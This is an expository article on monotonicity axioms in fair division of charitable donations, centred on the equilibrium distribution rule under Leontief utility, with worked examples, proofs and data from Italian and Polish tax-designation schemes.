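# Monotonicity axioms in resource allocation: does giving more, or valuing more, ever leave a recipient with less?

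## What is being divided, and who gives, values and receives?

Monotonicity axioms are conditions on rules that divide money or goods. In social choice (the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision) and fair division, an axiom is a property that a rule either has or lacks, and economists and computer scientists compare rules by the axioms they satisfy. A monotonicity axiom requires that when one quantity goes up, another does not go down. Two such axioms matter most for money that people give to good causes. A rule is contribution-monotonic if a larger gift from one donor never leaves any recipient with less. It is preference-monotonic if a recipient never loses money because somebody has come to value that recipient more. Some of the best-studied rules fail at least one of these axioms, although both seem like properties any sensible rule would have.

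### Donors, projects and a rule

A set N of donors contributes money to a common pool. Donor i contributes an amount C_i, which may be zero, and C_N is the sum of all contributions. A is the set of projects the pool can fund, such as charities, parks or research groups. Donor i assigns a nonnegative value v_{i,x} to each project x, and every donor values at least one project above zero. A donor approves the projects she values above zero, and A_i is the set of projects donor i approves.

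A distribution δ assigns an amount δ(x) to every project x. The amounts add up to exactly C_N, so no money is left over or refunded. A profile is the full list of contributions and valuations, and a distribution rule assigns a distribution to every possible profile. A monotonicity axiom compares what a rule returns for two different profiles, so it applies to rules, not to single distributions. Donors who contribute nothing have no influence on the outcome, so a newcomer's arrival is the same as a contribution rising from zero.

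*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) starts with an example with two donors and four charities, A, B, C and D. Donor 1 gives $900 and supports A, B and C. Donor 2 gives $100 and supports C and D. (C with a subscript denotes a contribution, not the charity.) There are at least three natural ways to divide the $1,000.

A central office could pool the money and give each charity $250. This split is equal, but A, B and C together get only $750, so at least $150 of donor 1's money goes to D, which she does not support.

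Or each donor could divide her money equally, on her own, among the charities she supports. Donor 1 sends $300 each to A, B and C, and donor 2 sends $50 each to C and D, so A and B receive $300 each, C receives $350 and D receives $50. Each donor's money goes only to charities she supports, but donor 2 might well regret her choice on learning that C already had $300 and that D had no other supporter.

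Brandt and colleagues propose a coordinated split of 300, 300, 300 and 100 among A, B, C and D. Donor 1 divides her money evenly among A, B and C, and donor 2 gives all of hers to D. This split is the one at which neither donor would want to redirect her own money.

### What a donor wants from the money

Whether the coordinated split is better than the others depends on what the donors care about. The model represents this with a utility function for each donor, which assigns a number to each distribution.

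Linear utility adds up the amounts the projects receive, each weighted by how much the donor values that project: u_i(δ) = Σ v_{i,x} · δ(x). Projects are then substitutes, so moving a dollar between two projects she values equally leaves her equally well off. Dichotomous preferences are the special case in which all values are 0 or 1, so utility is the total that approved projects receive.

Leontief utility, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, treats projects as complements. A donor's utility is the smallest ratio of funding to value among the projects in A_i, the set she approves, so u_i(δ) = min_{x ∈ A_i} δ(x)/v_{i,x}. The values work like quantities in a recipe. If a recipe needs two eggs per cup of flour, a third egg is no use without more flour. If all her values are 0 or 1, her utility is the amount given to the approved project that receives the least.

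With values of 0 and 1, the uncoordinated split (300, 300, 350, 50) gives donor 1 a linear utility of 300 + 300 + 350 = 950 and donor 2 a linear utility of 350 + 50 = 400. Their Leontief utilities are 300 and 50, the smallest amounts received by any recipient each donor values. If donor 2 instead values D at 2 and C at 1, her linear utility rises to 350 + 2 × 50 = 450. Her Leontief utility falls to 25, the smaller of 350/1 and 50/2, because she now wants D to have twice as much as C, and it has a seventh as much.

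The same calculations for the other splits, again with values of 0 and 1, show how much the two kinds of utility differ. In the last row, the whole pool goes to C, the only charity both donors support.

| Split (A, B, C, D) | Linear, donor 1 | Linear, donor 2 | Leontief, donor 1 | Leontief, donor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (250, 250, 250, 250) | 750 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Uncoordinated (300, 300, 350, 50) | 950 | 400 | 300 | 50 |
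| Coordinated (300, 300, 300, 100) | 900 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| All on C (0, 0, 1000, 0) | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

Putting everything on C is the best possible outcome for both donors under linear utility and the worst under Leontief utility. The axiomatic study of donor coordination began with linear utility, in papers by Florian Brandl and co-authors from 2021 and 2022. Brandt and colleagues changed the assumption partly because a distribution that leaves A, B and D with nothing may not be what the donors had in mind. They argue that treating charities as complements is closer to the spirit of charity. That seems right for a donor who wants to keep each of several causes alive, but wrong for one who supports two food banks doing the same work in the same town and doesn't mind which of them gets the money. Both utility functions are extreme cases, and much of what can be proved about monotonicity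 depends on which one holds.

### Efficiency, decomposability, strategyproofness

Three further properties of rules and distributions come up alongside the monotonicity axioms.

A distribution is efficient if no other distribution makes some donor better off and none worse off. With linear utility, only the all-on-C row in the example is efficient. With Leontief utility, the uncoordinated split is not efficient, because moving $10 from C to A, $10 to B and $20 to D gives (310, 310, 310, 70), which both donors prefer. Brandt and colleagues prove a test for the Leontief case. A project is critical for a donor if it is one of those with the smallest ratio, so that any cut to it would hurt her. A distribution is efficient exactly when every project that gets money is critical for some donor. In the uncoordinated split, C gets $350 but is critical for neither donor, since A and B are critical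 for donor 1 and D is critical for donor 2.

A distribution is decomposable if we can split it into individual gifts so that donor i's gifts add up to C_i and each donor gives only to projects she approves. The equal split is not decomposable because it sends $150 of donor 1's money to D, which she does not approve. In general, a distribution is decomposable if and only if, for every group of donors, the projects that at least one of them approves together receive at least as much as the group contributed.

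With Leontief utility the equal split is still efficient, because A, B and C are critical for donor 1 and D is critical for donor 2. An efficient split therefore need not be decomposable, and the uncoordinated split shows that a decomposable one can be inefficient. Even together, the two properties don't determine a unique split, since both the coordinated split and (310, 310, 310, 70) have them. In the latter, donor 2 has $30 in C that she would rather move to D.

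A rule is strategyproof if no donor can gain by misreporting her valuations. Dividing each donor's money equally among the projects she names is not strategyproof under Leontief utility. If donor 2 names only D, all her $100 goes there and her utility rises from 50 to 100. With dichotomous preferences the same rule is strategyproof, because her $100 adds 100 to her utility whichever of her approved projects receive it, and she has no control over anyone else's money. Group-strategyproofness extends the requirement to coalitions, and the version Brandt and colleagues use also requires that no coalition can gain by contributing less.

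### Whose money is it?

In the model so far, the pool consists of the donors' own money, so it grows whenever somebody gives more or joins. The donors have already decided how much to set aside, and the concern is that the money will go to the wrong mixture of projects. This differs from the older economic question of why people give too little to public goods.

In other settings the budget comes from outside. In participatory budgeting, for example, residents vote on how a city spends part of its funds but contribute no money themselves. Much of the work on participatory budgeting also assumes that each project has a fixed cost and is funded fully or not at all, whereas the projects here can absorb any amount. Contribution-monotonicity does not apply when the budget comes from outside, because nobody contributes. Preference-monotonicity still applies, but because the total is fixed, any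 money one project gains must come from the others.

Real donation programmes fall between the two. Since 2006 Italian taxpayers have been able to direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice through the *cinque per mille* ("five per thousand"). Signers with higher incomes direct more money. For the 2025 round, Padovanews' *5 per mille 2025* (2026) reports the Italian Revenue Agency's count of 96,540 eligible bodies, which share more than €602 million. According to Il Post's *A chi sono andati i soldi del 5 per mille* (2026), 18,460,316 taxpayers signed and 15,744,457 of them named a particular recipient. The other 2.7 million chose only a general field.

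Poland has a similar scheme for 1.5% of income tax. In 2026, over 17.2 million taxpayers directed a record total of more than 2.6 billion złoty through it, an average of 151 złoty each, according to finance ministry figures reported in Do Rzeczy's *Tyle Polacy oddali organizacjom. Rekordowa kwota* (2026). Taxpayers in these programmes cannot keep the money instead, so a rule for them does not need to encourage participation, as a rule for voluntary donors must.

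Both countries let a taxpayer name only one organisation, and a few organisations receive much of the money. Three Polish foundations received about 30% of the total. In Italy, Ferraro (2026), in *A chi vanno i fondi del 5 per mille?*, found that 100 bodies out of more than 90,000 received over half of one year's payments. Some of that surely reflects what taxpayers want, and Ferraro points out that the largest recipients are nationally visible and spend heavily on publicity. But the single choice can produce the same pattern without publicity, as another example from Brandt and colleagues shows. Ten donors have $30 each. All value the same common-disease charity at 2, and each values a different rare-disease charity at 1. If each may name just one charity, the common-disease charity gets all $300. If they divide their own money 2 to 1 without coordination, it gets $200 and the rare-disease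 charities get $10 each. The coordinated split gives it $50 and the rare-disease charities $25 each, which matches every donor's 2-to-1 ratio. Each donor's Leontief utility is 0 in the first case, 10 in the second and 25 in the third.

The Italian scheme also has a legal ceiling, which moves it closer to the outside-budget setting. Ferraro calculates that in the round before the €602 million one, taxpayers' choices came to €604 million but the ceiling was €525 million, so €79 million stayed in the treasury. Parliament has since raised the ceiling to €610 million, and according to Padovanews the 2025 round reached that too. Once the ceiling is reached, another signature adds nothing to the total, so anything its beneficiary gains comes from the other organisations' shares.

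When taxpayers sign for a field without naming a recipient, the state divides their money within that field according to the choices of taxpayers who did name one. What an Italian charity receives therefore also depends partly on how many people sign for other recipients in its field. The cancer-research foundation AIRC, the largest recipient, had €50.3 million from taxpayers who chose it directly and was entitled to €71.8 million after the redistribution.

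### Projects or people?

Charities, parks and research groups are public goods in the economist's sense. Money that reaches project C counts for every donor who approves C, whoever gave it, so donor 1's $300 to C raises donor 2's linear utility as much as donor 1's own. The recipient is the project, which has no utility in the model.

With private goods, each recipient is a person who cares only about her own share. Examples are heirs dividing an estate and users of a computing cluster who each need processors and memory in some proportion. Utilities can again be linear or Leontief, but they now depend on the bundle each person gets. Results for public projects do not always carry over to private goods. Brandt and colleagues prove that, for public projects with Leontief utilities, it is strategyproof to choose the distribution that maximises the product of utilities, each raised to the power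 of the donor's contribution. They point to a 2011 result by Ali Ghodsi and co-authors that maximising the product of utilities is open to manipulation when Leontief users divide private resources.

The distinction also affects what it means to lose. When people divide money among themselves, a person is worse off exactly when they receive less. With public projects, a project can receive less without any donor being worse off. For example, moving from the uncoordinated split to the coordinated one reduces charity C's funding by $50, but under Leontief utility donor 1 is as well off as before and donor 2 is better off. A condition that protects every project's funding would forbid that move, while one that protects every donor's utility would allow it.

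## What do contribution-monotonicity and preference-monotonicity require?

Both axioms protect the amounts that projects receive, but contribution-monotonicity protects every project and preference-monotonicity only one.

### The definitions

Let f be a distribution rule that gives project x the amount f(P)(x) at profile P. Brandt and colleagues define each axiom by comparing two profiles, P and P′, that differ in a single number.

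A rule f is contribution-monotonic if, whenever P′ differs from P only in that one donor i gives more (C′_i > C_i), f(P′)(x) ≥ f(P)(x) for every project x.

A rule f is preference-monotonic if a project never receives less when one donor values it more and nothing else changes. Formally, if P′ differs from P only in that v′_{i,x} > v_{i,x} for one donor i and one project x, then f(P′)(x) ≥ f(P)(x).

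The inequalities are weak, so a project may gain nothing from a larger gift or a higher value. They must hold for every such pair of profiles, so even one contrived counterexample shows that a rule fails. Economists who study private goods use separate axioms for a larger supply (resource monotonicity) and an extra claimant (population monotonicity). Here contribution-monotonicity covers both, because a newcomer brings money and counts as a donor whose contribution rises from zero.

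Some rules allow several distributions when there is a tie. For example, if a single donor has linear utility and values two projects equally, every split between them is equally good for her, and the Nash product rule allows them all. Greger (2025), in *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination*, counts such a rule as monotonic if the inequality holds for some choice of distribution at P and some choice at P′. This standard is lenient because the distribution chosen at P can differ from one comparison to the next.

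Each axiom concerns a change to one number, but applying it repeatedly covers many larger changes. If ten donors each give more, we can apply contribution-monotonicity ten times, and no project ends up with less. Similarly, if ten donors each come to value project x more, x does not end up with less. But if one donor raises her values for x and y together, preference-monotonicity allows either project to end up with less, because raising the value for y may reduce x's funding by more than raising the value for x increases it, and vice versa.

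Preference-monotonicity places no requirement on the other projects because a change in valuations adds nothing to the total. If we required that no project lose anything when a donor's value for x rises, no project could gain anything either, so the distribution would have to stay the same. Since we can turn any set of valuations into any other by raising and lowering one value at a time, the rule would then return the same distribution whatever the donors valued.

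A larger contribution adds to the total, which means we can make the stronger requirement that no project loses funding. If donor i gives an extra ε, the changes in all the projects' funding add up to ε. Contribution-monotonicity requires each change to be at least zero, so none can exceed ε. An extra $50, for example, can never raise any project's funding by more than $50, so contribution-monotonicity rules out sudden jumps as well as losses.

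### Reasons for the two axioms

Brandt and colleagues justify preference-monotonicity by arguing that a charity should not suffer from becoming more popular. *Sequential Payment Rules* (2024) makes the same point about a sports club that would do better if fewer voters approved it. A club that understood the rule might ask some of its supporters to leave it off their ballots. The organisers would then divide the money using ballots that understate support for the club.

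Contribution-monotonicity matters in practice because a pool that pays charities as gifts arrive should not have to take money back when a new gift comes in. A rule that gives the whole pool to the project whose supporters have given the most can force this. If donor 1 gives $100 and supports only a library, and donor 2 gives $99 and supports only a park, the library receives $199. If donor 2 then gives another $2, the park should have all $201, and the organisers would have to recover the $199 from the library. This rule is preference-monotonic, because extra support can only help a project win, but it is not contribution-monotonic.

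With a contribution-monotonic rule, the organisers can recalculate the distribution after each gift and pay every project the difference, which is never negative. The order of the gifts doesn't affect the final distribution, since the rule depends only on how much each donor has given and what they value. But if a donor changes her valuations during the year, some projects may already have received more than the new distribution gives them, even under a rule that satisfies both axioms.

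The importance of this reason depends on when the money is paid out. The Italian tax scheme collects all the choices for a year before it pays anyone, so its administrators would never have to recover money because a late gift changed the division. A charity could still complain that it would have received more if somebody else had given less, but that complaint is weaker, particularly if the charity's own supporters prefer the new distribution.

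### Two simple rules that satisfy both

Both axioms are easy to satisfy. A rule that divides the pool equally over all m projects gives each one C_N/m. An extra ε from any donor adds ε/m to every project, and a change in valuations doesn't affect the allocation, so the rule satisfies both axioms. It is preference-monotonic only because it ignores preferences. A rule that always sends the whole pool to the same charity also satisfies both axioms, and is preference-monotonic for the same reason.

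In the example with donors of $900 and $100, the equal split happened to be efficient under Leontief utility. It would not be efficient if the pool could also fund a fifth charity, E, which neither donor supports, because E would then get $200 that adds to neither donor's utility.

The uncoordinated rule does respond to preferences. Each donor divides her own money in proportion to her own values, whatever the others do. If V_i is the sum of donor i's values, project x receives

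f(P)(x) = Σ_i C_i · v_{i,x} / V_i.

This rule satisfies both axioms. Each C_i has a nonnegative coefficient, so raising C_i cannot lower the sum for any project. Raising v_{i,x} changes only donor i's term in the sum for x, and that term cannot fall because her fraction for x is v_{i,x} divided by v_{i,x} plus her other values.

Other projects can lose funding, as the definition allows. At first donor 2 values C and D equally, and the uncoordinated rule gives C $350 and D $50. If she comes to value D twice as much as C, she splits her $100 into about $33 for C and $67 for D. D's total rises to $67 and C's falls to $333, although no donor values C less than before.

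In the variant that Brandt and colleagues call the "uncoordinated rule", each donor divides her money only among the projects she values most, which is the best she can do on her own under linear utility. This variant also satisfies both axioms. When a donor's value for a project x rises, x either joins her favourites, stays among them (perhaps as the only one) or remains outside, so she never gives it less.

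Neither version is efficient. In the running example, with Leontief utilities, the last $50 of C's $350 benefits neither donor, but moving it to D would double donor 2's utility.

Greger gives an example of the same failure under linear utility. Two donors each have one unit to divide among three projects. One donor values the projects at 1.5, 1 and 0, and the other at 0, 1 and 1.5. Each donor has a utility of 1.5 if both give everything to their favourite projects, but 2 if both give everything to the second project, which neither likes best.

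Under the uncoordinated rule, no donor's gifts depend on anyone else's money or values, which makes the rule easy to prove monotonic but also makes it inefficient. An efficient rule has to move one donor's money in response to what another donor gives or wants, and the projects that money leaves may receive less. Efficiency creates this problem, not decomposability, since the uncoordinated rule is decomposable and satisfies both axioms. Preference-monotonicity and efficiency are still easy to combine if nothing else is required. With dichotomous preferences, giving everything to the most widely approved project achieves both, but leaves some donors with nothing. When contribution-monotonicity or fairness to each donor is also required, the outcome depends on the utility function. Brandt and colleagues report that the equilibrium distribution rule, which returns the coordinated split, is efficient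 and satisfies both axioms under Leontief utility, and that the Nash product rule violates both under linear utility.

### What the donor gets for her money

The monotonicity axioms concern what projects receive. Two further conditions concern whether a donor does well by contributing.

A rule satisfies participation if each donor's utility when she contributes is at least what it would be if she contributed nothing and the rule divided everyone else's money. Contribution-monotonicity implies participation. If no project receives less after a donor joins, neither her utility nor any other donor's can fall, whether utility is a weighted sum of the amounts or the smallest ratio of funding to value.

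Participation is a weak requirement because it doesn't account for what else the donor could have done with her money, such as giving her $100 directly to a charity she supports. Contribution incentive-compatibility accounts for this by requiring that whenever a donor gives an extra ε, the total spent on projects she approves rises by at least ε.

That definition fits dichotomous preferences exactly. For other linear utilities, *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) scales each donor's values so that the approved project she likes least is worth 1 per dollar, and requires her utility to rise by at least ε. This leaves her at least as well off in the pool as if she had given only to that least-liked project, but not necessarily as well off as if she had given to her favourite. The paper also considers a stronger condition that measures the gain against her favourite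 project, and proves that no efficient rule can satisfy it.

The equal split satisfies participation but not contribution incentive-compatibility. Before donor 2 joins, the equal split of donor 1's $900 gives each charity $225, so donor 2's two charities have $450 in total. Her $100 raises that to only $500, because half of it goes to charities she doesn't support. She would do better to give the money directly to her two charities.

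An example from Brandl and colleagues, scaled up here to gifts of $100, shows that a project can gain without a donor gaining, and vice versa. Donor 1 values project a at 1 and project b at 0, while donor 2 values a at 1 and b at 3. Donor 2 is already in the pool when donor 1 joins. The table compares four rules. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the donors' utilities.

| Rule | Before donor 1 joins (a, b) | After (a, b) | Donor 1's gain from giving $100 | Project that loses |
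|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50, 50 | 100, 100 | 50 | none |
| Uncoordinated | 25, 75 | 125, 75 | 100 | none |
| Utilitarian | 0, 100 | 0, 200 | 0 | none |
| Nash product | 0, 100 | 150, 50 | 150 | b loses 50 |

Under the utilitarian rule, all of donor 1's money goes to project b, which is worth nothing to her, because a dollar on b adds 3 to the sum of utilities and a dollar on a adds only 2. No project receives less because of her contribution, and participation holds, since her utility is 0 whether or not she takes part. Contribution incentive-compatibility fails as badly as it can without making her worse off for taking part.

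The Nash product rule has the opposite effect. If donor 1 gives t dollars, the rule chooses the split that maximises a^t · (a + 3b)^100, where a + b = 100 + t. For any gift up to $200, the solution is a = 1.5t and b = 100 − 0.5t. Each dollar from donor 1 therefore adds $1.50 to a, 50 cents of which comes out of b. This works like a matching grant for donor 1, and donor 2 is no worse off because her utility stays at 300. But project b loses half its funding if donor 1, who has no interest in b, gives $100. Brandl and colleagues prove that the Nash product rule is always contribution incentive-compatible under linear utility, and they point out that it may redirect other people's contributions towards the projects a new donor approves.

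A contribution-monotonic rule can never provide such a match. When a donor gives ε more, total funding rises by ε and no project loses money, so the projects she approves cannot gain more than ε in total. If the rule is also contribution incentive-compatible, those projects must gain exactly ε and every other project's funding must stay the same. The uncoordinated rule does this, and so does the coordinated split in the running example, where donor 2's arrival adds $100 to D and changes nothing else.

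Participation still matters when the budget comes from outside, because a voter can stay at home. The usual benchmark is strict participation, under which voting must make a voter strictly better off unless she already has everything she could want. Brandl and colleagues restate it in terms of contributions. If 40% of other people's money goes to projects a donor approves, strict participation guarantees that more than 40% of her own will, whereas contribution incentive-compatibility guarantees that all of it will. The equal split fails to meet even the weaker guarantee in the running example, since exactly half of donor 1's money, and exactly half of donor 2's, goes to C and D. According to *Fair mixing* (2017), the utilitarian rule and the egalitarian rule, which puts the worst-off voter first, also violate strict participation.

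An efficient rule can satisfy participation but not preference-monotonicity, or the reverse. For approval ballots with a fixed budget, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) find in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* that the Nash product rule satisfies participation but fails preference-monotonicity. They also construct an efficient, decomposable rule that is preference-monotonic but fails participation. Their smallest known example has five projects and 45 voters, so the failure may not occur in small groups.

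## Why does the equilibrium distribution rule satisfy both axioms?

In the example with gifts of $900 and $100, the equilibrium distribution rule (EDR) returns the coordinated split of $300, $300, $300 and $100. Brandt and colleagues prove that under Leontief utility the rule is efficient and group-strategyproof and satisfies both monotonicity axioms. The proofs are short, and nearly all use one fact about which projects a donor pays for.

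### Which projects each donor pays for

As before, a donor's critical projects are those with the smallest ratio of funding to value. This smallest ratio is her utility, so project x is critical for donor i when δ(x) = v_{i,x} · u_i(δ), and every non-critical project y she approves receives more than v_{i,y} · u_i(δ).

Suppose we split a distribution δ into gifts, where δ_i(x) is the amount donor i gives to project x. The distribution is in equilibrium if, for some such split, no donor can raise her utility by spending her C_i differently while everyone else's gifts stay the same. Brandt and colleagues show that this happens exactly when every donor gives only to projects that are critical for her.

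To see why, suppose donor i gives money to a project y that is not critical for her. If she moves a small enough amount from y to her critical projects, spread over all of them, their ratios rise and y's ratio stays above them. Her utility goes up, so the original split was not an equilibrium. Now suppose all her money is already on her critical projects. If she splits the same total any other way, at least one of those projects gets less, so its ratio drops below her old minimum and she is worse off.

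In the example, donor 1's critical projects are A, B and C, and she gives $300 to each. Donor 2's only critical project is D, and she gives all of her $100 to it. The split (310, 310, 310, 70) is not an equilibrium, because donor 2 would give $30 to C, which is not critical for her.

Efficiency follows because in equilibrium every funded project is critical for whoever pays for it. A group also cannot do better by jointly redirecting its money, because any such change gives some project less of the group's money, and that project was critical for at least one member who paid for it.

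Greger proves that when all values are 0 or 1, the rule picks the most equal decomposable distribution. It makes the smallest amount that any project receives as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, and it does the same for the donors' utilities. With other values this no longer holds. Suppose two donors give $30 each, and their values for projects a, b and c are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The most equal decomposable split for the projects is (20, 20, 20), and the most equal one for the donors is (15, 30, 15), which gives each donor a utility of 15. The equilibrium is (12, 24, 24). Donor 1 gives 12 to a and 18 to b, and for both projects the total received divided by her value is 12. Donor 2 gives 6 to b and 24 to c, and for both projects the total received divided by her value is 24.

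### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

The EDR is a rule only if every profile has exactly one equilibrium. Brandt and colleagues prove this using the Nash product, which is the product of the donors' utilities, each raised to the power of her contribution. Maximising this product is the same as maximising Σ_i C_i · log u_i. Since u_i is the smallest ratio, we can treat the utilities as variables and require v_{i,x} · u_i ≤ δ(x) for each donor i and each project x she approves, with the amounts δ(x) adding up to C_N.

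At the maximum, each requirement has a multiplier λ_{i,x} ≥ 0, which measures how much the objective would rise if we relaxed that requirement slightly. The multiplier is zero unless x is critical for donor i. The conditions for a maximum are

Σ_x λ_{i,x} · v_{i,x} = C_i / u_i for every donor i,

and that Σ_i λ_{i,x} equals the same constant for every funded project x.

Let donor i give λ_{i,x} · δ(x) to project x. She gives nothing to non-critical projects, because their multipliers are zero. For her critical projects δ(x) = v_{i,x} · u_i, so her gifts add up to u_i · Σ_x λ_{i,x} · v_{i,x} = C_i, which is all she has. The gifts of all donors therefore add up to C_N, so the constant must be 1, and each project receives δ(x). Every donor gives only to her critical projects, so the distribution that maximises the Nash product is an equilibrium.

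We also need the converse. Let δ* be an equilibrium with gifts δ*_i(x), and let δ be any other distribution of the same total. Donor i's utility at δ is at most δ(x)/v_{i,x} for every project she approves. If we take logarithms, weight these bounds by her equilibrium gifts and add up over all donors, we get

Σ_i C_i · log u_i(δ) ≤ Σ_x δ*(x) · log δ(x) − K,

where K does not depend on δ. The right-hand side is largest at δ = δ* and nowhere else, and at δ* the two sides are equal. So an equilibrium has a strictly higher Nash product than every other distribution, and there can be only one.

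In the example, moving from (300, 300, 300, 100) to (310, 310, 310, 70) raises donor 1's utility, which has exponent 900 in the product, by about 3%. It cuts donor 2's utility, which has exponent 100, by 30%. The first change adds 29.5 to the logarithm of the product and the second subtracts 35.7, so the move lowers the product.

The multiplier λ_{i,x} is the share of project x that donor i pays for, so we can read it as her personal price for each dollar that x receives. If each donor could choose any distribution she could afford at her own prices, all of them would choose the same one. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium, after an idea Erik Lindahl put forward in 1919. *Coordinating charitable donations with Leontief preferences* (Brandt, Greger et al., 2025, *Journal of Economic Theory*) lists returning the only Lindahl equilibrium among the rule's properties.

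### Why misreporting does not pay

Suppose donor 2 gives $400 instead of $100. Each of the four charities then receives $325. Donor 1 gives $325 each to A and B and $250 to C, while donor 2 gives $75 to C and $325 to D. If donor 2 named only D to leave C to donor 1, donor 1's money would be split equally among A, B and C. Those three would have $300 each, and D would have $400. Donor 2 still cares about C, so her utility would fall from 325 to 300.

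The general proof that no group can gain in this way starts with each donor's critical projects at δ, which are the ones that limit her utility. If she is at least as well off at δ′ as at δ, each of these projects must have at least as much money at δ′. If she is strictly better off, each must have strictly more.

Suppose some group could misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses, and let G be a group of this kind that we cannot enlarge. Let T be the set of projects that were critical for at least one member of G. After the misreport, no project in T gets less and at least one gets more, so the total given to T rises. The members of G were already giving all their money to T, so some outsider k must now give more than before to a project y in T.

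The outsider k reports truthfully and gives only to her critical projects, so y is critical for her at the new distribution. Her new utility is therefore δ′(y)/v_{k,y}, which is at least δ(y)/v_{k,y} because y did not lose money. That in turn is at least her old utility, so k is no worse off and could join G, which contradicts the choice of G. The same argument works if members of the group also give less money than before.

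Greger proves the stronger result that, for Leontief utility, the EDR is the only rule that is group-strategyproof, responds continuously to changes in the donors' values, and always returns a distribution in the core. A distribution is in the core if no group of donors could make all its members better off by withdrawing their contributions and spending them separately. Any rule that meets these three conditions must satisfy both monotonicity axioms, even though neither axiom is among the conditions.

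### When a donor gives more

To prove contribution-monotonicity, let δ be the equilibrium before one or more donors raise their contributions and δ′ the equilibrium after. For each equilibrium, fix a split into gifts in which donors give only to their critical projects. Suppose for contradiction that some projects lose money, and let L be the set of those projects.

Together the projects in L receive less than before, so some donor i gives less to L, and in particular less to some project y in L. She must have given y something at δ, so y was critical for her then. Her contribution has not fallen, so the money she withheld from L has gone to projects outside L, and at least one of these, z, gets more from her than before. Since she gives to z at δ′, z is critical for her there. Now compare the ratios of y and z by donor i's values:

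δ′(z)/v_{i,z} ≤ δ′(y)/v_{i,y} < δ(y)/v_{i,y} ≤ δ(z)/v_{i,z}.

The left inequality holds because z is critical for her at δ′, the middle one because y lost money, and the right one because y was critical for her at δ. So δ′(z) < δ(z), which means z lost money too. But z lies outside L, which contains every project that lost money. This is a contradiction, so L is empty and no project receives less.

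Donor i would have had to take money from a project that was already among her neediest and had since become poorer, and give it to one that had not become poorer. A donor who wants balance never does that, but a donor with linear utility may, which is why the Nash product rule could take $50 from project b in an earlier example.

The proof does not assume that the equilibrium is unique, so it gives a second proof of uniqueness. If one profile had two equilibria, we could treat either as the "before" and the other as the "after". Each equilibrium would then give every project at least as much as the other equilibrium does, so the two would be the same.

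### When a donor values a project more

Suppose donor i's value for project x rises from v to v′ and nothing else changes. Let u_i be her utility function with the old values and u′_i the one with the new values. Only the ratio for x changes, so if the money stayed where it was, her utility would be

u′_i(δ) = min{u_i(δ), δ(x)/v′}.

Two cases arise, depending on which term is smaller.

If project x still has more than she needs, so that u_i(δ) < δ(x)/v′, then x was not critical for her before and is not critical now. Her critical projects are therefore the same. Under the old split into gifts, every donor still pays only for critical projects, so the old distribution is still an equilibrium. Since the equilibrium is unique, δ′ = δ, and x receives the same amount as before.

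**Project x now limits her utility, so δ(x)/v′ ≤ u_i(δ).** Then u′_i(δ) = δ(x)/v′. Strategyproofness means that a donor with the new values cannot gain by reporting the old ones, so u′_i(δ′) ≥ u′_i(δ). Her utility also cannot exceed the ratio for any project she approves, so δ′(x)/v′ ≥ u′_i(δ′). Combining these gives

δ′(x)/v′ ≥ u′_i(δ′) ≥ u′_i(δ) = δ(x)/v′,

and multiplying by v′ gives δ′(x) ≥ δ(x).

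The gifts of $900 and $100 illustrate both cases. C has $300 and D has $100, so donor 2's value for C can rise from 1 to 3 without changing the distribution. If that value rises to 4, she wants C to have four times as much as D, so she moves about $23 from D to C. Donor 1 then gives C a little less and A and B a little more, which leaves about $308 each for A, B and C and $77 for D.

The effect is larger with two donors giving $30 each. The distribution starts at (12, 24, 24), and donor 2's value for c then rises from 1 to 2.

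| | a | b | c | Donor 1's utility | Donor 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 2 values c at 1 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| Donor 2 values c at 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 15 |

Donor 2 now gives all her money to c, because its ratio is 30/2 = 15 and b's is 20, so only c is critical for her. Donor 1 gives 10 to a and 20 to b, which both have a ratio of 10 by her values. The axiom requires that c not lose, and it gains 6. Project a loses 2, although donor 2 never supported it and donor 1's values have not changed. This happens because donor 2 has stopped paying 6 towards b, and donor 1 makes up part of the gap with money that used to go to a. If donor 2 had kept reporting her old values, the split would have stayed at (12, 24, 24), and her utility under her new values would have been 12 instead of 15.

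We can do without strategyproofness here, because the argument for contribution-monotonicity works again. If x had lost money, some donor would have moved money from a project y that lost money to a project z that did not. Then z cannot be x, so its value is unchanged, and y's value is unchanged or higher. A higher value for y only lowers its new ratio, so the chain of inequalities still ends in a contradiction. This matters later for utility functions under which the rule is no longer strategyproof.

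### Can new money simply go on top?

Because the EDR is contribution-monotonic, organisers can pay projects as gifts arrive, since new money never lowers a project's total. It can, however, lower the amount a particular donor gives to a project, as when donor 2's gift increases from $100 to $400.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor 1's gifts before | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Donor 2's gifts before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
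| Donor 1's gifts after | 325 | 325 | 250 | 0 |
| Donor 2's gifts after | 0 | 0 | 75 | 325 |
| Change in the project's total | +25 | +25 | +25 | +225 |

The organisers can pay out the amounts in the last row without any charity having to return money. But all $300 of the new money came from donor 2, and $50 of it has gone to A and B, which she does not support. The organisers can avoid this only by changing the records so that $50 of donor 1's earlier gift to C counts as donor 2's, and the $50 for A and B counts as donor 1's. Every donor is then recorded as paying only for projects that are critical for her.

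If the organisers hold the pool and pay charities in its name, this is just bookkeeping, but it is harder if donors pay charities directly on the organisers' advice. Brandt and colleagues point out that a rule that only makes recommendations has to return equilibrium distributions, because otherwise some donor would rather not follow the recommendations. If donor 1 has already sent $300 to C, the organisers can't follow the "after" rows of the table.

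Donor 2 might also prefer to bypass the pool. With donor 1's gifts fixed at $300 each, she could give $50 of her new money to C and $250 to D herself. Both would have $350, and her utility would be 350 instead of the 325 she gets through the pool. Group-strategyproofness does not rule this out, because it covers a donor who misreports her values or keeps some of her money, but not one who gives to the same charities outside the pool after everyone else has committed their money.

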